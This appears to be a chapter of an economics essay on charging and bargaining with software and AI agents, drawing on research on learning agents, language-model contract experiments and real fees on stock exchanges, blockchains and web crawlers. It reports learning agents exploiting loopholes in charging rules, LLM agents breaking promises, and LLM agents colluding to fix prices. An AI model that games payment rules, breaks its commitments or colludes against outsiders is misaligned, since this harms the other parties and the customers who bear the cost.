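Agents can also change their behaviour faster than a planner updates its charges. Suppose the planner sets today's charge per batch equal to the cost that A's last batch imposed on B yesterday. If A ran three batches yesterday, today's charge is $5, and A runs only the batch worth $6. Tomorrow's charge then falls to $1, and A runs three again. Social welfare alternates between 3 and 5. Its average of 4 is higher than it would be with no charge, but well below the 6 that a steady charge of $3 would achieve.

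The planner can stop the swings by reacting more slowly. If it moves the charge only halfway towards yesterday's figure, a charge of $5 falls to $3 the next day. A then runs two batches, and the second costs B $3, so the charge stays there. But slower adjustment also leaves the charge wrong for longer whenever B's business changes.

So far A has looked only one day ahead. An agent that learned from rewards over several weeks could find that it does better under the original rule by running nothing one day and three batches the next. After an idle day there is no last batch, so the charge is zero. A earns $12 every second day and never pays a charge. Its average of $6 a day is more than the $5 it gets by reacting to each day's charge. But social welfare alternates between 0 and 3, and the average of 1.5 is half of what it would be without the charging rule.

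Workers in the AI Economist's simulations learned a similar trick, alternating between high and low incomes to reduce their average tax. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first $10 of a year's income and 10% on anything above that. Somebody who earns $10 in each of two years pays $10 altogether, while somebody who earns $20 in one year and nothing in the other pays $6. The planner could still improve on standard taxes, partly because it kept learning as the workers' behaviour changed.

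The learning refineries that drove down the price of pollution permits exploited a different rule in a similar way. No one had to program these tactics, because agents that seek reward will find any loopholes in the payment rule. On the server, the owner can close the loophole by publishing the schedule of $1, $3 and $5 and applying it to the current day's batches, so that A's behaviour today can't change what it pays tomorrow.

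### Language models that face fines

An agent built on a language model can respond to a charge without retraining if someone describes the charge in its prompt. This is closer to the situation of a firm that rents its agent, although in most experiments the money exists only in the prompt.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Each round, a model also chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the sanctioning group, members could spend their own tokens to reward or punish one another.

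The game comes from *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), an experiment with human players by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Each player had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. In a group of four, a contributed token returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a player gains 12 by keeping all 20. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, so four would cancel that gain. Most people avoided the group that allowed punishment at first, but nearly everyone eventually joined it and contributed almost everything.

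The language models behaved less consistently. Some sustained high contributions, some moved back and forth, some contributed less and less, and others stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often failed to cooperate, while some conventional models cooperated reliably.

This result is less discouraging for corrective charges than it may seem. In the game, punishing a free rider costs the punisher tokens but benefits the whole group, so a selfish player would rather leave that to others. A model that carefully calculates its own interest may refuse both to contribute and to punish. When a server's owner collects a charge automatically, the other agents don't have to pay to enforce it.

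The choice of model also mattered in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Groups of agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when they could spend resources to punish one another, but groups running GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. These models are now several generations old, and models from the same period differed so much that the results are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

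*Institutional AI* (2026) tested sanctions imposed by an outside authority. The agents ran competing firms in a simulated market, where they could raise profits at buyers' expense by restricting supply together. The researchers ran three versions of the market 90 times each: one unregulated, one in which the prompt prohibited collusion, and one with published rules, monitoring and enforceable sanctions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the unregulated runs and 5.6% of those with sanctions. The written prohibition alone made no reliable difference.

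This is the most encouraging language-model result for charging agents, because the harm fell on outsiders and the agents had an incentive to cause it. But the sanctions were combined with monitoring and a way to regain good standing, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a fine. The comparison with the written ban does suggest that consequences mattered more than wording.

Language models can also respond to ordinary taxes. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models simulated up to 100 workers who chose how much to work, while another model proposed the income tax. It found taxes that produced higher social welfare than those set by a standard formula. The workers responded to the tax because their prompts described what they valued, including income.

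A deployed agent may have no such instruction. If A's firm tells its agent only to finish all the queries by noon, the agent can read that each batch costs $3 and still run all three. The firm could tell it to run a batch only when it is worth more than the charge, which is far cheaper than retraining. But the firm would also have to tell the agent what each batch is worth, and the case for charging assumes the firm already knows this.

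## Do agents strike the bargains that theory predicts?

An agent that faces a fixed charge only has to decide how much to do, but one that bargains also has to find a deal that benefits both sides, get the other side to accept it, and keep to it. On the server, Coase's argument predicts that B will pay A between $2 and $5 to drop its third batch. Researchers have tested such predictions on agents that learn from rewards and, more recently, on language models.

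### Contracts that any agent can veto

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let learning agents sign contracts before a game begins. One agent proposes a contract listing payments that depend on what each agent does. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game. If all accept, the program that runs the game makes the payments. Agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes what their actions earn.

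The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other player, and if both defect, the payments cancel out.

| First player | Second player | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
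| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2. With the contract, if the other player cooperates, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −1.5. If the other defects, cooperating yields −1.5 and defecting yields −2. Both players therefore cooperate and get −1. Each prefers −1 to −2, so both accept the contract. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

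The paper's main theorem covers much more complicated games. It assumes that every agent can observe everything relevant, that only one agent may propose a contract, and that contracts can attach a payment to any combination of circumstances and actions. Payments must be able to reach R/(1 − γ), the most an agent could earn over the whole game, where R is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is the weight an agent gives each step relative to the one before. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100. Under these conditions, every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats produces the highest possible social welfare.

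In the proof, no agent accepts a contract that leaves it worse off than having no contract, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total payoff minus what the others would get without one. It can reach that maximum with a contract that makes the plan with the highest total worth following and leaves every other agent exactly as well off as without a contract. A selfish proposer will therefore choose such a contract and keep the whole gain. On the server, if A may run freely, B would propose paying A only $2 to stop the third batch, whereas A would propose that B pay the full $5.

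The veto blocks the tactic from the game of Chicken, where one player's unwanted promise forced the other to give way. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows everything, which rules out the private information behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. But the theorem fails if two or more agents may propose, because an agent can then use one contract to improve its own fallback in the next negotiation, even if this reduces total welfare. The guarantee is therefore lost if agents take turns to propose, though that would seem fairer. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments instead, which may reduce welfare.

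### What the learning agents did

The researchers tested contracts with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste, and a contract could have the other agents jointly pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece it removed. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them are nearby, so agents can deplete them by eating too many. A contract in that game could make an agent pay up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four others around it.

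In the third game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars that are about to merge. Each moment of delay costs the ambulance 100 and each car 1. The ambulance proposes a payment rate. It then pays each car that lets it pass, based on how far back that car stays, and collects from each car still in front. Without payments, any change in behaviour that helped the ambulance would make at least one car worse off.

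A standard learning method worked well in the simplest games but fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Early in training, the agents haven't learned how to behave under a contract, so the proposer can't tell a good contract from a bad one. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The agents spent the first nine-tenths of it practising under randomly chosen contracts, and the rest learning which contracts to propose and accept.

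In all but one version of the three games, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single program trained to control all of them. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents did best because there were enough apples for both. The central program is a weak benchmark because it has to learn every combination of the agents' actions. The contracting agents often beat it by a wide margin, so it often failed to find the best plan.

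The researchers also decided that a Cleanup contract would pay for waste removal and that a Harvest contract would penalise eating isolated apples. The agents only had to agree on a single number, which is much easier than working out what a contract should cover.

### Gifts and shared rewards

For comparison, Christoffersen and colleagues let agents give away part of their reward at any step without a contract. They cite a proof that such gifts leave a game's equilibria unchanged. Once both players in a prisoner's dilemma have moved, a gift reduces the giver's reward and can't change what the other player did. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, and the other player expects this and defects. In the simple games, agents that could give gifts ended up with the same poor outcome as agents that couldn't.

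Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied an agreement that needs less drafting, in which players commit to share their future rewards. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other 3. If each player keeps a share s of its own reward and hands over the rest, defecting is worth s to the player who defects, while cooperating returns 3(1 − s) to the cooperator. Cooperating is better when s is below ¾, so each player needs to give up only slightly more than a quarter of its reward.

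The limit on s depends on both the number of players and who affects whom. If each of three players spreads the benefit of its cooperation equally over the other two, the limit falls to ⅗. By the same arithmetic, it would be ¼ for ten players, who would have to give away three-quarters of what they earn. But if the players form a ring in which each one's cooperation helps only the next, they can still keep ¾, because each has to share only with the neighbour it depends on.

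An agreement of this kind could work on the server without anyone counting batches. Suppose A gives B 40% of its gains and takes on 40% of B's losses. A then earns $4.40 from two batches and $3.60 from three, so it stops at two. If A is allowed to run freely, it could earn $12 without an agreement, so it would also want at least $7.60 to sign. B would still be better off paying that, since it would lose $6 instead of $9. But each firm has to know the other's profits and losses, and A could keep more money by understating its gains.

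### Language models that write their own contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the harder job of writing the contract. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash, which ran with and without reasoning and was counted as two models. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The newest of these models date from late 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

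The models played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the public goods game, each contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one earns a bonus at the other's expense. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, until both charge $2.

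Before a game with contracts, each model proposed a contract and voted for as many proposals as it liked. Each model then decided whether to accept the proposal with the most votes. The researchers compared contracts with three other arrangements. In the first, models played the same partner repeatedly. In the second, a reputation system, they met changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. The fuller of its two versions also showed the records of those partners' own past partners. In the third, models could hand their decision to a mediator, a program with a published plan that the models also proposed and voted on.

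In the table, 0% means that everyone acts selfishly and 100% that everyone cooperates fully.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Fuller reputation system | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Simpler reputation system | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
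| Same partner repeatedly | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the trust game, mediators and repeated play both did slightly better than contracts. The weaker models often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, whereas a signed contract left them with a simpler decision. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller reputation system can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. But everyone acting selfishly is also an equilibrium, so no one could have predicted the gap between 23% and 80% from the theory alone.

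Most of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating each player's best choice whatever the others did. This was true of 94% of proposals in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with success rates of 83% for Claude and 50% to 67% for the other models. In most of the games, at least one proposal got every player's vote 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players accepted the winning contract even more often.

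The gains differed between models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% without reasoning and 106% with it, so payments left it with more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. GPT-5.2 averaged 83%, Qwen 78%, Claude 56% and GPT-4o 45%. Claude's low figure came mostly from the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. That result varied a great deal between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

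The last column of the table shows what might happen if users switched to models that earn more. The researchers started with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increased the share of those doing better than average. Without any arrangement, this drove out the few cooperative models, but under contracts it removed the models that handled contracts badly. Because the calculation reuses the payoffs from the original matches, it doesn't show whether models trained to win at contracting would find ways to exploit their partners.

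### Promises with and without enforcement

The contracts in CoopEval took effect automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also tested promises that agents could break. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each holds chips for only one colour. One can promise to supply a chip for the other's later move, but may keep it when the time comes.

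Across six models, agents failed to honour 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. These figures include any failures by agents that had run out of chips. Contracts enforced by a program raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum, and agents accepted 86% of the contracts on offer.

Contracts in plain language did worse than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in plain language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, slightly fewer than the players needed. But agents with a plain-language contract seemed to assume that it covered everything they needed, and they made fewer further deals.

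On half of the boards, one player could reach the finish alone while the other needed help. Theory predicts that the weaker player will compensate the stronger one for helping and that both will gain. Without contracts, no model achieved this on any of these boards. Contracts written in code raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's, perhaps because the models tended to split obligations evenly without looking for a deal that rewarded both. This is roughly the opposite of the outcome in the theorem, where the proposer keeps everything. In another version, players could trade points directly, and the stronger player often did well by making take-it-or-leave-it offers.

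### Haggling with private information

In these games, each player knew what the others stood to gain. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, hid that information in 15,000 negotiations over goods. They told each buyer only the most it should pay and each seller only the least it should accept. The five models tested were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, two versions of Gemini 2.5, and DeepSeek-V3.

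When a worthwhile deal existed, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. Some deals failed, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would suggest. These rates weight every deal equally, so they don't show how much of the possible gain the agents lost. Tough bargaining didn't seem to prevent agreement. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price and then conceded quickly. It captured 77% of the gains and closed almost 96% of the worthwhile deals.

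In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would destroy value. Most models walked away, but some gave in under pressure. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. On the server, A would make an equivalent mistake if it accepted $3 to drop its second batch, which is worth $4 to A and costs B only $3. The theorem doesn't cover such losses, because it assumes that the parties never sign a deal that hurts them.

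*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) examined 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer that knew more about demand. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. If delay reduces the value of a deal, the extra rounds waste between 21% and 34% of the possible gain, depending on how impatient the parties are. The weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. A simple program that checks the profit before signing would prevent most of these losses.

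The buyer's share also depended on the choice of model. When a model negotiated with itself, that share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. But the prompt's instructions about how patient each agent should be mattered far more, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain.

Either principal can therefore improve its share by changing a line in its agent's prompt. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom, in which owners give their agents more and more stubborn preferences and deals collapse. If A's firm tells its agent to accept no less than $4 for the third batch, and B's firm tells its agent to pay no more than $3, the agents will fail to make a deal that both firms wanted.

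### Enforcement and larger groups

In almost all of these experiments, a program could monitor every relevant action and transfer points between the players. A contract on the server would need similar access, through the server's logs, to pay A for each batch it gave up. A contract that paid for honest reviews would be much harder to automate, because someone has to decide which reviews are honest. Willis and colleagues list courts, self-executing contracts on a blockchain and programs that inspect each other's code as possible ways to enforce commitments. They assume in their calculations that one of these works.

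The groups were also small. Wyse and colleagues and both haggling experiments used pairs, CoopEval used two or three players, and Christoffersen and colleagues used at most eight. Unanimous consent becomes much harder to get as groups grow, even without free riders or hold-outs. If each party accepts a good contract 95% of the time, independently of the others, three parties will all accept it 86% of the time, but fifty will all accept it only 8% of the time. Real servers and websites may have thousands of users, so a contract that needs everyone's signature would have almost no chance of being accepted.

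### Deals at outsiders' expense

A veto lets an agent block a deal that would harm it, but outsiders to the deal have no veto. All of these experiments measured success by what the participants gained, so a deal that harmed outsiders would have counted as a success. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this danger and give collusion as an example.

In one of the games, the traveller's dilemma, two competing sellers "cooperate" by both charging the highest price. The game divides the money so that the sellers' average payoff always equals the lower of their two prices. That price averaged about $2.19 with no arrangement and $4.13 with contracts, and it reached the maximum of $5 after selection for higher earnings. The contracts solve the sellers' social dilemma, but they are also price-fixing, which harms customers who don't appear in the game.

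Giving the customers a vote would prevent such deals, but it would bring back the problem of getting thousands of parties to agree. A competition authority could instead forbid certain contracts, as it does for people. This should be feasible when agents write their contracts down, because investigators can read them.

Agents can also collude without a contract. Hadfield and Koh give two possible reasons why learning algorithms keep prices high. An algorithm may never try enough low prices to discover that undercutting pays. In simulated financial markets, algorithms can also learn to avoid aggressive trading permanently after a few unlucky results, so they all trade cautiously and earn more. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence outside the laboratory when they studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had to infer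 which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it. If the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other, there would be no contract for investigators to find.

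## What happened when software agents were charged in real markets

Stock markets, blockchains and websites already charge programs for the load they put on shared systems. The programs' owners pay real money, whereas in most experiments with learning agents the researchers wrote the charge into the agent's reward. Many of the programs that incur real charges follow fixed rules and don't learn, but their owners can rewrite them when costs change.

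### A fee on stock-market messages

Automated traders send exchanges a constant stream of messages to place, change and cancel orders, and a regulator looking for manipulation has to process all of them. The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), a non-profit body that monitored all the country's stock markets, used to recover its costs through fees on trading volume, so traders paid nothing extra for sending more messages per trade. On 1 April 2012 IIROC began charging for messages as well. Flanagan (2012) reported in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* that IIROC wanted its fees to reflect what drove its costs.

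IIROC based the fee on average cost. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, estimate that IIROC spent about $850,000 a month on computing, while traders sent about 3.3 billion messages a month. That comes to $0.00026 a message, close to the $0.00022 that traders paid in April. A separate fee of about $0.055 per trade covered IIROC's other costs. Pigou's rule would set the fee at the cost of one more message, which is probably near zero until the computers approach capacity, plus any burden on other traders who have to process that message.

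Malinova and colleagues compared March with April for shares in 248 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Messages fell from 20.0 million to 14.6 million a day. The value of trading was also about a quarter lower in April, which may explain part of the fall. But the 94 accounts that sent the most messages cut them by 31%, while everyone else's fell by only about 4%, a difference that a general fall in trading wouldn't obviously produce. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) also found that high-frequency traders' messages fell, by about 20%.

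The response was surprisingly large for such a small fee. An average account in the heavy group sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost $55 at April's rate. Its 5,000 trades would have cost $275. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty was partly responsible. IIROC divided its costs among traders after the month had ended, so nobody knew the price of a message when sending it. If a few large firms cut back, the others would pay more for each message. Some programs began sending fewer messages in the last days of March, before the fee took effect.

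### Why the fee hit useful programs

Many of the heavy users were market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same share at all times. Suppose a share is worth $20, and a market maker offers to buy at $19.99 and sell at $20.01. It earns a cent on an ordinary trade. If news raises the value to $20.05 before the market maker updates its offer, a faster trader buys at $20.01 and the market maker loses 4 cents. Each update takes a message, so a fee on messages encourages market makers to update less often and to protect themselves by widening the gap between their two prices.

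That gap, the bid-ask spread, widened by 9% in April. Someone buying $10,000 of an average share paid about $7 for half the spread, up from about $6.40. Malinova and colleagues found that institutions paid wider spreads when they accepted other traders' offers, but also earned more on those trades because the offers were more often out of date. Institutions' overall returns didn't change. Small investors didn't pay significantly wider spreads, but they lost more when others accepted their offers, and their overall returns fell.

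Much of this is a transfer from one trader to another. The study covers two months and doesn't estimate social welfare or show whether IIROC's costs fell. But it does expose a flaw in the charge, which exempted some registered market makers but not the high-frequency firms that did the same job informally. A message uses computing capacity but can also keep prices current for everyone else, so a corrective charge should subtract that benefit from the harm.

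### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update together. Anyone can pay to add a transaction, which may run a small program. Every computer that keeps a full copy has to process the transaction and store it permanently. Ethereum measures the work in units called gas and limits the gas in each block of transactions. A new block arrives about every 12 seconds.

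Until August 2021, users bid for space in a block and paid whatever they had bid. Since then, every transaction has had to pay a base fee per unit of gas, which the software recalculates after each block:

b′ = b × [1 + ⅛ × (u − T)/T].

Here b is the current base fee, b′ is the next one, u is the gas the block used and T is the target. At launch, T was 15 million and a block could use at most 30 million (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*). Suppose the base fee is 40 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and a block uses 24 million gas. That is 60% above the target, so the next base fee is 40 × (1 + 0.6/8) = 43 gwei. It would be 45 after a full block and 35 after an empty one. The network destroys the base fees it collects, and users can add a tip for whoever assembles the block.

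Ethereum's base fee is meant to keep average use close to a chosen level, according to the *EIP 1559 FAQ*. Nobody calculates marginal harm, so the fee works like the price of permits under a cap, and a badly chosen target would produce the wrong price.

Liu and colleagues compared the weeks before and after the change. Overall fees hardly changed at first, which makes sense because the target for average use was the same as the old limit. But users waited less for their transactions to go through, and the prices they paid within each block varied less. Under the new rules, a user can state a maximum and pay less if the base fee turns out to be lower. Users who bid this way paid a median of 45 gwei, compared with 54 for those who bid the old way.

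### Space and order

The base fee charges for the space a transaction takes up, but a bot can also do harm through the transaction's position in the queue. Suppose a customer is about to spend $1,000 on a digital token. A bot sees the pending order and buys first, which pushes up the price, so the customer gets only $990 worth. The bot then sells at the higher price. It pays the same base fee on its two transactions as it would on two harmless ones of the same size.

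The customer's $10 is a transfer to the bot, but society loses when people avoid trades for fear of being exploited and when bots use resources to race one another. Profits from choosing the order of transactions are called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Liu and colleagues found that MEV became a much larger share of block producers' income after the reform, mainly because block producers no longer kept the base fee. That may have given them more reason to pursue MEV.

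### Why bots flood cheap networks

Base, Optimism and Arbitrum process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and periodically record the results there. They keep pending orders private, which makes it hard for bots to trade ahead of a customer. Bots looking for price differences between exchanges also can't see when a trade is about to create one, so they send transactions blindly. Each transaction checks prices when it runs and trades only if it finds a profit.

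Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes a trading bot on Base. In a successful trade, it made $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. For every success, it sent about 350 transactions that found no trade. If all its successes were this small, the bot would break even only if a failed attempt cost less than 0.03 cents. It used about 132 million gas per success, whereas a simple trade of this kind can take as little as 200,000.

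*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) explains the volume with a model in which anyone can send attempts and bots keep entering until the expected profit is zero. Suppose one opportunity worth $1 appears at a random point in a block. If bots send n attempts in random order, each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the first to run after the opportunity appears. If each attempt costs 5 cents in fees, bots send 19, because each then has a 1-in-20 chance of winning $1 and breaks even on average. At half a cent, they send 199.

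The base fee does little to stop this when a network has spare room, because the fee then falls towards its minimum. Failed attempts still use computing power and storage. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) reports that a full history of Base, launched in 2023, takes up 9.0 terabytes, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum, launched in 2015.

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* reports that in early 2025 arbitrage bots used 51% of all gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, the two cheapest networks, and 7% on Arbitrum, which had a higher minimum price. Flashbots' bot seems to have been an extreme case, since Wang and colleagues cite a success rate of 6–12% for such attempts on Base and Optimism. Flashbots designs auctions meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in making it look large, but the independent figures are about as high.

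Pahari and colleagues counted transactions that changed nothing on the ledger except to pay fees. Between September 2023 and July 2025, these made up 2.6% of transactions on Ethereum, 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base. The base fee is only part of the reason for Ethereum's low figure. Services there also test bots' transactions in advance and pass on only those that succeed, so most failures never reach the ledger. Most of the speculative arbitrage bots on Optimism and Base lost money once the researchers included the cost of failed attempts.

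Some of these transactions cause harm unrelated to space. On Ethereum, 53% of those that ran without an error were part of a scam in which the attacker creates an address resembling one the victim has used. The attacker sends an empty transfer from it, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong address and send money there. The attacker pays the normal fee even though the transaction might lead to a theft.

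### A minimum price on Base

Base first tried to limit spam by reducing capacity. In June 2025 it cut its target for gas use from 70 million to 50 million per block. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34%, but other use also fell, by 24%.

In December 2025 Base introduced a minimum gas price, which it then raised four times. Wang and colleagues compared the period after each step with an equally long period before it.

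| Minimum price (gwei) | Start | Change in spam | Change in other use | Spam's share of gas afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 5 December | −40% | +9% | 16.8% |
| 0.0005 | 18 December | −55% | +19% | 9.8% |
| 0.001 | 23 January | +104% | −6% | 11.6% |
| 0.002 | 3 February | +48% | −6% | 14.5% |
| 0.005 | 20 February | −20% | −3% | 9.9% |

Spam used about 27% of gas before the first increase in the minimum price, and mostly less than 10% from March to June 2026. Its share rose after two of the five increases, perhaps because volatile prices created more opportunities for arbitrage. In the model, doubling the value of an opportunity offsets doubling the price per attempt. The comparison has no control group, so other changes may have contributed, but the minimum price appears to have reduced spam much more selectively than the cut in capacity did.

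Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026, with weaker results. Over 90 days, spam fell by 23% and other use by 16%, so spam's share fell only from 21.5% to 20.0%. Three short-lived bot programs produced 45% of February's spam, so a single successful strategy can distort the results for an entire network.

A minimum price comes closer than the base fee to charging for the work each transaction creates on an uncrowded network. But the developers of Base raised its minimum step by step without publishing an estimate of marginal harm. Too high a minimum would deter useful transactions, including the many tiny payments between agents on Base.

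### Selling a place at the front

Arbitrum began charging for faster transaction processing in April 2025. Its Timeboost system delays ordinary transactions by 200 milliseconds and auctions a one-minute right to skip the delay. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the pivot payment for a single prize, so it covers what the strongest losing bidder gave up. Users who don't bid also wait, but the price doesn't include any harm to them.

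Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, compared Arbitrum with four other networks from February to June 2025. They counted identical transactions that the same sender submitted within two seconds, a tactic bots often use to race for an opportunity. These duplicates fell sharply on Arbitrum relative to the other networks, and Arbitrum's revenue rose. Comparing Arbitrum before and after the change suggests that duplicates fell by roughly 36–44%.

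Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, reach a much less favourable conclusion using data up to April 2026. About 30% of transactions sent through the fast lane failed. But the failure rate across the whole network fell slightly, from 13.8% to 12.6%, so the two studies don't really contradict each other. Bots may race less in the ordinary queue while still sending speculative transactions through the fast lane.

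The auction price fell sharply when competition weakened. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. In February 2026 one of them, Kairos, which resells access to the fast lane, began offering a dedicated service for traders who exploit price differences between exchanges. The other two apparently became its customers and bid less often. Kairos then won about 91% of auctions, and the average price fell from $10–$30 a minute to less than $6. Kairos also collected many of its payments inside the transactions, so traders who paid this way owed nothing for priority when an attempt failed. That removes much of their reason to send only attempts that are likely to succeed.

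### What a crawler costs a website

AI crawlers are programs that copy web pages to train models or answer questions. The sites they visit pay for the computers and bandwidth. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand for material from Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has increased greatly since the start of 2024. The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media rose by 50%, which Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes to AI crawlers.

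Some pages cost much more to serve than others. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages on servers near its readers, but a request for an obscure page often has to go to a main data centre. People mostly read popular pages, whereas crawlers visit everything. According to Wikimedia, bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures cover comparable traffic, a bot's page view created, on average, more than three times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

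A corrective charge would also depend on timing. After the announcement of Pope Leo XIV's election in May 2025, readers rushed to one article while editors kept changing it, so the stored copies were constantly out of date. The charge would be close to zero for a popular page on a quiet day and much higher for an obscure page at a moment like that.

Even a small charge might change crawlers' behaviour, because Wikipedia already offers its content as bulk downloads. Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling it page by page. But a crawler's owner who pays none of Wikimedia's costs has little reason to write separate software for the downloads. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes similar strain on open-source software projects, many of which can't afford to sue.

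### Paying for each crawl

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. The system lets a website block an AI company's crawler, let it in free or charge it. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* lists Condé Nast, *TIME* and the Associated Press among the first users. Cloudflare also started blocking AI crawlers by default on new websites.

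This is a price for access. Cloudflare justified it by pointing out that AI companies use publishers' work to answer questions without sending visitors to the publishers, and didn't base its case on server load. By Pigou's reasoning, when a publisher loses a visitor to a better service, the loss is partly a transfer. If publishers stop producing work that readers and AI companies both value, that is a further loss, which a charge for server load wouldn't prevent. But a publisher that sets its own price has no reason to limit it to the marginal harm. If a crawl is worth 2 cents to an AI company and costs the site a hundredth of a cent, a price of 5 cents prevents a worthwhile crawl.

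The scheme's pricing has since moved even further from server load. A year after the launch, Cloudflare called crawling "a crude measure of value" in *Making AI search smarter* and said it was turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. It is testing arrangements with companies such as Ceramic.ai and You.com. Under Ceramic's version, publishers earn money when their content appears in search results. Payment would therefore depend on how often a page is shown, regardless of how much load crawlers put on the site. A page that crawlers fetch a thousand times but that never appears in results would earn nothing.

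Big publishers have also bargained directly with AI platforms. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing deals between them in the year to mid-2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A volunteer project with a congested server has much less to offer in such a negotiation.

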